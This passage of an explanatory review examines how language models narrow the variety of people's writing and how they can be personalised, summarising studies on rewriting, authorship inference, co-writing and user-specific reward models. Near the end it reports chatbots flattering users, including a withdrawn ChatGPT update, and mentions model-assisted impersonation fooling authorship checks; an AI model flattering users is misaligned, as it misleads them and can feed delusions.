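The paper reports large shifts even for "minimal edits", but its instruction for these was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which sounds like a request for a complete rewrite. The instruction to revise for grammar is a better test of light editing. Without the expert's feedback, it moved essays by an average of 0.04 with Gemini and 0.05 with GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.35 and 0.24 for the "minimal" edits. A writer who asks only for grammar corrections therefore keeps far more of the original. Measured with a different embedding, grammar revisions moved essays about three times as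 far when the models also received the feedback, probably because the feedback discussed claims and evidence as well as wording.

A small edit can change what a writer meant. One student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, told to revise for grammar, dropped the "perhaps" and wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason. A writer who checked only the punctuation would miss the reversal. Abdulhai and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

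They also looked at writing with more at stake, peer reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They selected about 9,000 papers that each had one review by a person and one that a detector classified as written by a model. The average score was 4.43 out of 10 in the model-written reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. About 14 per cent of the human reviews listed poor clarity among the main weaknesses, compared with 6 per cent of the model-written ones. Differences between papers can't explain these gaps, because each paper had both kinds of review. Differences between reviewers might, since a reviewer who has a model write the review may also have read the paper less carefully.

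### Asking a model to keep the voice

*Voice Under Revision* (Van Nuenen, 2026) tested whether telling a model to preserve a writer's voice works, using 300 personal stories that included Reddit posts and transcripts of people talking about their lives. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story three times, once for each of three prompts. One prompt asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, one only to rewrite it, and one to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone".

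Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style, such as contractions, commas and average word length. For each, he calculated Cohen's d, which is the change in the average divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small change, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The table shows the average size of the change across all 13 features.

| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve, preserving voice |
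|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |

Asking the models to preserve the voice reduced the change by about a third, from an average of 1.11 to 0.76. The choice of model mattered more. GPT-5.4 changed the stories less when told only to improve them than the other two models did when told to keep the voice.

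When asked simply to improve the text, all three models changed each of the 13 features in the same direction as one another. Contractions, for example, fell by 31 per cent and commas rose by 67 per cent. In one story about a break-up, "I'm absolutely broken" became "I am absolutely broken". Asking the models to keep the writer's voice worked well for some features, and GPT-5.4 and Claude even slightly increased the number of contractions. But it hardly affected the loss of words such as "I" and "me", or of small grammatical words. Van Nuenen suggests that such a request stops models from adding flourishes but does less to stop them from removing things.

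The narration changed as well. Phrases such as "looking back" became more common, while "because" and similar words became rarer. The writers sounded as if they had already come to terms with what had happened. Both changes persisted when the model was prompted to use the author's voice.

The request called for some change. A human editor asked to improve a conversation transcript would also add commas, and the study includes no human editor for comparison. Nobody asked the 300 narrators whether they liked the new versions. The better evidence of a poor fit is that the models pushed the words of such different people in the same direction, and kept doing so after being told not to.

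A model can change everyone's writing in the same direction without removing the differences between people. If it added two commas to every condolence note, Anna would still use fewer than Tomasz. In van Nuenen's data, the differences shrank much less than the average moved. Claude's rewrites varied less than the originals on 45 of 58 features, with a typical reduction in variance of 26 per cent, but the average distance between a story and the centre of its group fell by only 9 per cent.

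Van Nuenen tried to match each rewritten story to its original by finding the one with the most similar style among all 300 originals. Guessing would succeed 0.3 per cent of the time. The method succeeded for 14.3 per cent of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7 per cent of Claude's and 1.0 per cent of Gemini's. The low rates could mean that the rewrites lost most of each writer's style, but matching can also fail when a model changes every story in the same way, because a polished version of one person's story may be closest to the original of someone who already wrote that way. Subtracting the average change from every rewrite before matching would show how much of each person's style was left.

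### Guessing who wrote a text

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a computer can still infer things about an author after a model has rewritten the text. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026, but the models used for rewriting, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro, are several generations old.

The researchers first checked how much rewriting reduced variety. They took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer-science abstracts from before ChatGPT, and asked each model either to rephrase them or to correct their syntax and grammar. They then scored the complexity of each text's writing and compared how much the scores varied. The paper's headline result is a fall in variance of 21 to 50 per cent (about 11 to 29 per cent in standard deviation). Of the 12 main combinations of model, instruction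 and type of text, 11 reduced the variance. The exception was Llama 3, which increased it by 23 per cent when it corrected the abstracts.

For the second test, Sourati and colleagues used essays, speeches and other texts whose authors' characteristics were known. They trained classifiers to infer those characteristics from the original texts, then ran the same classifiers on the rewritten versions. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. The last column, calculated from the other three, shows how much of their advantage over guessing was lost after rewriting.

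| Characteristic | Original text | Rewritten text | Guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

Rewriting removed between a third and a half of the classifiers' advantage over guessing on most characteristics, and nearly all of it on age. The average fall was only about six points because the classifiers weren't much better than guessing to begin with.

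The information may still be in the text, though. Suppose a classifier has learned that older people write longer sentences, and the model then lengthens everyone's. The classifier will label too many people as older, even if older people's sentences are still the longest. The mistakes did lean in particular directions after rewriting, with the classifiers more often labelling authors as older, male and Democratic, including authors who were Republicans. Training new classifiers on the rewritten texts would show whether rewriting removed the information or only misled the original classifiers.

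Sourati and colleagues also report that rewriting eliminated many known links between word choice and personality, but some of these links had barely changed in size. For instance, the correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055 and was no longer statistically significant. The link between neuroticism and negative emotion words was stronger to start with and remained significant, at 0.190 before and 0.199 after.

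### Trends since ChatGPT

About 778,000 of the 880,000 texts in the study by Sourati and colleagues were not used in these rewriting tests. They come from a separate comparison of writing before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which covers Reddit stories, computer-science abstracts and articles from Patch, a network of local news sites, all from 2018 onwards.

In all three collections, the variance in writing complexity followed a steeper downward trend after the release than before it, though for the abstracts it had already been falling. The researchers also used a detector to estimate each month's share of AI-written texts, then tested whether this share helped predict the variance in later months. It did for Reddit and the abstracts but not for Patch.

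Such a prediction doesn't establish a cause. If thousands of inexperienced writers joined the Reddit forum after 2022, they might have used AI more and also written more alike for other reasons. The rewriting tests show that models can narrow the range of people's writing. The trends are consistent with this happening on a large scale, but they can't show how much of the decline in variety came from AI.

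*LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, a study of 372,793 essays at four American universities, proposes that models make wording more varied but ideas more alike. Karouzos and colleagues found the same combination in stories written by tuned models.

### Writing together with a model

In the rewriting tests, the model's output is the final text, whereas people who write with a chatbot can reject its suggestions, edit them or ask again. The early experiments gave people less freedom. Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write very short stories with no ideas from a model, with one idea or with up to five. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, with the largest gains among the less creative writers, but the AI-assisted stories were also more alike. Padmakumar and He (2023) had reported a similar loss of variety among people writing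 with a model that suggested how to continue their text.

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 200 people write short stories in one experiment and 400 write sales pitches for a camera in another. Half of each group could use GPT-5 mini however they liked. The researchers also promised half the participants a bonus for originality and the other half a bonus for technical quality.

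Among people with access to a model, 91 per cent in the first experiment and 83 per cent in the second asked for at least one complete draft. The drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with "I woke up". But people rarely handed in a draft unchanged. Their edits and further requests restored much of the missing variety, though by most measures the final texts were still more alike than those by people who wrote alone.

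Among people who had access to the model, those who could earn a bonus for originality wrote more varied pitches than those rewarded for quality. Their stories were also more varied, but that difference could have been due to chance. People rewarded for originality kept using the model but copied less of its text, and their writing scored slightly lower on technical quality. So some of what looks like the model's voice in people's writing reflects how much effort they think the task deserves. Practice didn't seem to help, since people with more experience of AI relied more on its suggestions and produced more similar texts.

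*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 estimates, from 19 studies, of how much more alike AI-assisted work was than unassisted work. The average effect, given in the conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), was 0.334 standard deviations, which is small by the usual convention. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the AI-assisted work would be higher than a random score from the unassisted work about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if AI made no difference.

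Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a specific problem, such as improving public transport. There was no strong evidence that the effect differed between writing, visual art and very open tasks such as listing uses for a paperclip. Comparisons of real essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common also showed a small effect. A few studies found that people's ideas stayed more alike after they stopped using the AI, but de Rooij and Biskjaer consider this result tentative.

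All of these experiments compare people with one another, so they don't measure whether the help suited any one of them. If a model made everyone's sales pitch clearer in the same way, the pitches would become more alike, but every writer might still be pleased with the result.

### Who may prefer the model's voice

Some people have good reasons to want a voice that isn't their own. They may include people who find writing hard, as the gains of the less creative writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment suggest, and people whose ordinary way of writing counts against them. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, warn about the loss of variety but acknowledge that a standard language can reduce bias against people who use nonstandard dialects. Someone who writes to a landlord or an employer in a second language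 may be in the same position. Abdulhai and colleagues admitted only native speakers to their trial, so it left out many of the people most likely to welcome the model's voice.

Rewriting by a model can also protect a writer's privacy. A job applicant may be glad if an employer can no longer guess her age from her cover letter. But the protection is unreliable, because rewriting pushes the guesses in particular directions, and a young applicant may come across as older. The clues that a model removes can also be useful to the writer. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani point out that missing function words, repetition and spelling mistakes can be early signs of Alzheimer's disease, and a model that polishes a person's emails would hide these signs from a doctor or relative.

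How much a person wants to sound like themselves can depend on what they are writing. Mei might be happy to send the tax office a letter that anyone could have written, but she would want her story about the colleague's father to sound like her, because the family knows how she talks.

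## Attempts to fit a model's voice to one person

To get a note that sounds like her, Mei could describe how she writes, paste in old emails, or chat with the model for a while and hope it picks up her manner. The model could ask her what she wants, or a developer could train it on her choices or her writing. Further training has produced the best imitations so far, but it is the method ordinary users are least able to try.

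### Following an instruction

Santurkar and colleagues found that asking 2023 models to answer survey questions as a particular group would moved their answers only modestly closer to that group's. To investigate a possible cause, Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a disagreement and tested during training whether the models could still take the other side on request.

The questions came from CDEval, a collection of everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers at opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. The researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each end of each dimension, for 12 training runs per model. They set aside all the questions about work and family, and a third of the others, for testing.

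To measure the default, the researchers asked the model the test questions without guidance. To measure steerability, they described a principle, such as putting personal choice first, and told the model to answer by it. A question counted as steerable only if the model could do this for both sides. To measure recognition, they asked the model which of the two answers matched the described principle.

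During instruction tuning, the models' default answers changed before their steerability did. Within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all test questions. Steerability declined more gradually, but by the end Llama 3.1 almost never passed the steerability test, because it gave the trained answer whichever side the prompt described. RLHF and DPO also shifted the default and reduced steerability, which fell further when the optimisation pressure was higher.

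When steering failed, the model usually also failed to recognise which answer matched the requested view. Much less often, it recognised the right answer but did not give it. The researchers then trained the final Llama models on recognition questions for both sides. After a few updates, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90 per cent, while the default changed little. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice with that kind of prompt may explain some of the recovery. But the result suggests that a developer can keep a narrow default and still restore the model's ability to depart from it.

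Multiple-choice tests may also exaggerate how soon users would notice a problem. When the models answered in their own words, steerability fell later in training. Some versions that no longer picked the requested option could still argue for it in free text, although this ability also declined with more training.

Dierking and colleagues do not claim that their experiment describes deployed models. They used a deliberately one-sided training signal, whereas companies train on many objectives at once. GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial assistant, had already gone through OpenAI's post-training and was still highly steerable towards either side when the experiment began. Ordinary post-training had therefore left it able to take a stated view on these questions, though hard training in one direction could remove that ability.

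Under their proposed remedy, which gives each perspective a target share of replies, the share that a perspective ends up with is proportional to

(share under ordinary training)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

where α = β / (β + η), and a smaller η means a heavier penalty for missing the target. Suppose ordinary training leaves a prayer in 2 per cent of condolence notes and the target is 50 per cent. With α = 0.5 the share rises to 12.5 per cent, and with α = 0.8 it rises to about 31 per cent. For a fixed η, a perspective with a positive target never disappears completely, however strong the optimisation pressure.

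The method uses two model judges. One identifies which prompts involve a given dimension, and the other rates where each reply falls on it. Training moves the pooled ratings for those prompts towards the target. In a preliminary test, a Llama model learned to favour one side of a rewarded dimension, while its spread of views on another moved closer to the target. But a pooled target doesn't determine who gets which reply. For example, half of all notes could contain a prayer without Tomasz being more likely than Anna to receive one.

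### Learning from examples and conversation

If Mei can't describe her style, she might paste in some of her writing instead. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested this using Amazon product reviews by 100 people. Six models each received three reviews by one person and had to write a review of a different kind of product in that person's style. Each model wrote four reviews per person, half of them with detailed guidance on style and an instruction not to copy.

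The researchers measured the results with an embedding designed to place texts by the same author close together. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. An imitation passed if it was within 0.265 of the person's own reviews, the distance that best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs. The table shows five of the models.

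| Model | Average distance from the person's reviews | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.449 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.484 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.490 | 1.5% |

The sixth model, GPT-5.2 Pro, never passed either. Apart from Gemini, the models were on average no closer to the person than a random other reviewer would be, and most were further away. This fits the earlier evidence that tuned models write in a style outside the human range. Gupta and Ishihara had picked people with unusually consistent styles, which should have made the task easier.

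Gemini did best largely by copying. With the simpler prompt, it reproduced 743 sentences exactly, and it still copied 690 when told not to. The two halves of the people's own reviews had 58 exact matches, although that comparison involved half as many pairs of texts. In one case, Gemini reused the complaint "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" but made it about "the developers". Mei might not mind seeing her own phrases again, but a note assembled from her old emails could sound strange to people who had received those emails.

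The evaluation also relied on an embedding, and nobody asked the reviewers whether they recognised themselves in the text. A note can suit Mei even if it fails a test of authorship. The results do show that a few samples didn't move most current models far from their usual style, much as Nieth and colleagues found for whole genres.

In conversation, models adapt to some features of a person's writing without being asked. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, took everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews and had models replace one speaker's lines from the sixth turn on. They tested eight sizes of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, each in a base and a tuned version. For features such as length, they scored the match between a reply and the line before it as

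similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the two values. If Anna writes 10 words and the model replies with 30, the score is 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. The researchers used the same formula for the frequency of pronouns, articles and other small grammatical words. They also counted repeated names and words that had not appeared in the previous line.

There were 48 comparisons for each feature, one for each of the 16 models on each of the three collections. In 81 per cent of them, the model's replies matched the previous line's length significantly better than lines taken at random from other conversations did. In 62.5 per cent, they matched it better than the original speaker had. In 79 per cent of the comparisons for word reuse, the models reused the other person's words more than the original speaker did. Tuned models generally adapted less than base models, though they repeated names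 more often.

So a tuned model's style isn't fixed, even when nobody asks it to change. But this adaptation is shallow, since a model can answer Anna's ten words with ten words in its usual voice. The prompt also told the models to continue a conversation, not to help a user, and users don't always want a model to match their style. Someone who types a hurried question with no punctuation may still want a careful answer.

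### Asking the user

A chatbot could also ask people what they want before it replies. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose the questions in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*. They used problems in medicine, mathematics, social situations and common sense, each with 50 simulated users. A user typically cared about only two to four of 20 to 30 possible features of a reply, such as humour or formal definitions. A system could ask five questions, and GPT-4.1 then wrote a reply based on the system's guess about the user's preferences.

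One system in the comparison was a Llama model trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded only for how well its final reply suited the user. On one medical problem, eight users with entirely different preferences all got the same first three questions, about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention. None of the eight cared about any of these topics. On the mathematics problems, the model never changed its next question in response to an answer. The training was meant to discover individual tastes, but it produced a routine that worked tolerably on average.

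Bose and colleagues' own method, CAPE, first learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. One version sorts users into types. After each answer it updates its guess by Bayes' rule:

new probability of a type ∝ old probability × chance that this type would give that answer

Suppose half of users are casual and half formal, and that 10 per cent of casual users and 80 per cent of formal users would reject a conversational tone. A user who rejects it is then 89 per cent likely to be formal, up from 50 per cent. The system next asks the question that should reveal the most about the rest of the user's profile. In an example from the paper, a user who rejected a conversational tone was next asked about formal definitions, while a user who wanted one was asked about humour.

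The table gives results for the main version of CAPE, which uses continuous scores instead of types. A result of 0 means the reply was no better than one written without information about the user's preferences, and 100 means it was as good as one written from the user's full profile.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social situations | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained by reinforcement learning | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
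| Typical preferences, no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| CAPE | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

Replies based on typical preferences, written without asking the user anything, closed about three quarters of the gap between GPT-4.1's ordinary reply and the ideal one. Most of the ordinary reply's shortfall therefore came from missing what these users typically wanted, not from treating them all alike. Asking CAPE's five questions closed 16 to 29 per cent of the remaining gap, depending on the subject.

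This is some of the best evidence for a well-chosen average, but it depends on simulated users, who may disagree with one another less than real people do. GPT-4.1 also judged its own replies. A good average score can also hide users whom the typical reply suited badly.

Asking users what they prefer also has drawbacks. Bose and colleagues cite a study in which 29 per cent of leading models' attempts to find out a user's preferences led to replies that fit the user worse than a generic one. Anna, who wants two plain sentences, would probably not answer five questions to get them.

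### A reward that depends on the user

The reward models described earlier have no term for the rater, so an obvious change is to add one. Poddar and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, proposed a way to do this. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) adapts the method for general use with language models, in these steps:

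1. The system takes several pairs of replies that one user has already compared, with the user's choices.
2. A language model converts the replies into lists of numbers.
3. A second network, the encoder, combines these into an estimate of the user's taste. The estimate is a short list of numbers, z, together with a measure of how uncertain each number is.
4. The reward model takes z along with a reply and gives a score for that user.
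5. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model until they predict the user's choices on other pairs.

The Bradley–Terry formula still converts rewards into choice probabilities, but the rewards now depend on the user's z. If Tomasz's z gives the prayer a reward of 2 and the all-purpose paragraph a reward of 1, the predicted chance that he picks the prayer is 73 per cent. If Anna's z gives them rewards of 0 and 1, the chance that she picks the prayer is 27 per cent. A reward model without z, fitted to equal numbers of people like Tomasz and people like Anna, would predict 50 per cent for both. Developers can train a single assistant that also receives z and can write differently for each user.

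Poddar and colleagues report that the method predicted choices more accurately on datasets with diverse preferences. But better predictions don't guarantee better replies, and a new user must make some comparisons before the system has any information about them. The method also can't learn a taste that nobody in the training data has. If none of the raters cared about religion, for example, no value of z would represent a user's wish for a prayer. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues that, for methods that describe taste with a few numbers, the users in the data must differ in the ways that matter for individual recommendations.

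### Training on one author's books

The strongest evidence that a model can leave its default voice comes from training on a single author. In an experiment described earlier, writers and models imitated well-known authors, and expert readers strongly preferred the human versions. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 of those authors. Readers who didn't know which was which compared the fine-tuned models' excerpts with the human imitations, judging faithfulness to the author's style and the quality of the writing.

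| Readers | Chose the fine-tuned model for style | Chose the fine-tuned model for quality |
|---|---|---|
| 28 experts with creative-writing training | 74% | 58% |
| 516 college-educated members of the public | 80% | 70% |

The paper's headline figures are larger because they are odds ratios. The figure for the experts' judgement of style, 8.16, is the odds of choosing the model's excerpt (about 2.9 to 1) divided by the odds of choosing the human one (about 1 to 2.9), so it is roughly the square of the ordinary odds.

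The result held for nearly all of the 30 authors. Readers chose the model's excerpts more than half the time for 29 of them when judging style, and for 28 when judging quality. Fine-tuning also removed much of what made the text recognisable as a model's. A detector flagged 97 per cent of the excerpts written from prompts, even though those prompts included samples of the author's work, but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts tended to reject the more detectable excerpts, partly because of their clichés. After fine-tuning, this tendency largely disappeared.

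These findings contradict the strong claim that a tuned model can't acquire an individual voice. They don't show that the voice would satisfy its owner, because readers, not the imitated authors, judged the excerpts. The researchers also didn't test whether a model trained on one author would score well as an imitation of another, which would help show whether the models matched their authors more closely or just wrote better in general. Readers compared the model's excerpts only with other people's imitations, not with the author's own passages.

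Most people have also written far less than a novelist. The median cost was $81 per author, and the lowest was $25, which at the researchers' prices implies about 0.9 million tokens of training text, or roughly 650,000 words (fewer if the training repeated the books). Imitations were no better for authors with more text, which suggests that somewhat less might be enough, but the study doesn't show whether Mei's few hundred emails would be.

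### What chatbots let users change

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice and discovered how much some users cared about the older model's voice. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes a user who had relied on GPT-4o for creative work, role-play and "emotional nuance". The day after the removal, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying users. According to TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users*, he later announced a warmer GPT-5 that would be "not as annoying (to most users)" as GPT-4o. He also said the company had learned that it needed "more per-user customization of model personality".

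The protest shows that a vocal group preferred GPT-4o's voice to another shared default, which is evidence against the idea that a default suits nobody. It does not show that people wanted a voice fitted to them individually. OpenAI (2026) later wrote that the feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their options for customisation. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates how many people liked the model, because it was no longer the default and OpenAI had restored it only for paying users.

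ChatGPT now has a default personality and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes four other settings, for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Each can be set to more, less or default, which gives 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations. But a personality mainly affects how ChatGPT talks to the user. OpenAI says the style of an email or other draft follows the request and its context, not necessarily the chosen personality, so Anna could select Efficient and still get the usual condolence note.

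Custom instructions are more flexible because users can write whatever they like in them. OpenAI's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025) lists them among the ways to make ChatGPT "sound like you". ChatGPT can also remember details from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes an improved memory system, in use since June 2026, that builds up a summary of the user in the background. Users can read and correct this summary. If Tomasz had once mentioned his parish, ChatGPT might take it into account when he asked for the note.

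OpenAI's own tests suggest memory has improved but remains unreliable. The feature's score for following users' preferences rose from 55.3 per cent in 2025 to 71.3 per cent in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. In the examples OpenAI published, memory changes the content of replies more than their voice. When a user who likes wildlife photography asks for help with a trip to Singapore, the version with memory recommends a bird park and a night safari, but both versions are long, with headings, day-by-day plans and lists of advice.

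Claude users can set instructions for all conversations or for one project, and can choose styles that can draw on their own writing, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features*. OpenAI has added ready-made voices, while Anthropic is removing most of its own. Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* says that the Concise, Explanatory and Formal styles will go, but that users will keep any styles they have made and can call them up with a typed command. Claude also keeps a running summary of a user's role and preferences, including their preferred formatting, according to Syracuse University.

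Gemini can use more personal information. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (January 2026) describes an optional feature that connects it to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. Gemini could learn a lot from these sources about what Mei does and whom she knows. Her emails also show how she writes, but Google's examples are about finding tyres and planning holidays, not about sounding like the user.

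### The case for a shared default

If people can choose a model's voice, some may choose one that flatters them. Futurism's *To the Curb* criticised Altman's call for customisation on these grounds, noting that flattery from chatbots has contributed to some users' delusions. A reward model fitted to one person's choices could learn to reward praise as easily as it learns to reward short replies. The scores in Bose and colleagues' experiments could not reveal this problem, because they measured only how well a reply matched the user's preferences.

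A shared default can also flatter people. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew for flattery in April 2025 applied to everyone by default, and OpenAI's published rules already said that the assistant should help users, "not flatter them", as Fortune reported. Developers could let users adjust the tone while keeping the same standards for facts and advice. For instance, ChatGPT's setting for less warmth is supposed to leave the length and completeness of a reply unchanged. But tone can't always be separated from these standards. If Mei asks whether her funny story is suitable for a grieving family, a warmer answer may be less honest.

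Emotional attachment is a related worry, and it can form around a shared voice too. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one person who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. By the time OpenAI retired the model, Altman was saying relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept", according to Fortune (2026).

Personalisation could also create an echo chamber, in which a model that has learned someone's politics answers every question from that side. A shared default avoids this for people who disagree with it, but it may create an echo chamber for those who agree, and it gives everyone the same slant. A model trained on one person's values might become harder to steer towards the opposite view, as Dierking and colleagues' models did. But instructions and memory leave the model unchanged, so the user could still ask for the other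 side of an argument.

Stereotyping is the most clearly measured risk. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that tuned models roughly doubled the real differences between groups when they answered as members of those groups. A chatbot that learns only that Tomasz is Catholic might therefore give him a caricature of a Catholic's note. Asking Tomasz what he wants would help, but CAPE also uses patterns from other people to fill in answers to questions it has not asked. Bose and colleagues warn that these patterns can carry social biases, and recommend telling users when a reply relies on an inference and letting them correct that inference.

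A model can also draw wrong inferences from detailed personal data. Google gives the example of a father with hundreds of photos from golf courses. Gemini might infer that he loves golf, when he goes there because he loves his son. Google also warns of "over-personalization", where the model connects unrelated topics. Users have to notice such mistakes before they can correct them.

Any system that remembers people has to store information about them, and a request for a condolence note may reveal a death, a religion and a family quarrel. OpenAI tells users that to remove a remembered fact they must delete the saved memory, the chat where it came up, and any other source that contains it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Google leaves its connections to other apps off unless the user turns them on, and says it does not train Gemini directly on people's inboxes or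 photo libraries.

Researchers have also tried to reduce how much data personalisation needs. Poddar and colleagues' method requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) proposes a way to learn different preferences without that information. CAPE has only about 12,000 parameters, so its estimates about a user could stay on the user's device, although the questions and answers would still be sensitive.

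A model that can imitate Mei's writing for her could also do it for a fraudster. Gupta and Ishihara report low success rates, which is reassuring about attackers who only paste in a few samples. But they also cite an experiment in which more elaborate attacks with open models fooled authorship-checking systems up to 78 per cent of the time. The results from models fine-tuned on novelists' work suggest that someone with enough of a person's writing could imitate it well. Offering only a shared default voice does little to prevent this, because anyone can fine-tune an open model.

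The simplest argument for a good default is that many people never change it. Willison notes that when ChatGPT offered a menu of models, many users stayed with GPT-4o even after better ones became available. If they treat personality settings the same way, improving the default would help them more than adding options. An OpenAI update in January 2026 made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality better at adapting its tone to the context. Tomasz might then get a gentler reply without opening a menu, though he would still have to mention the prayer.
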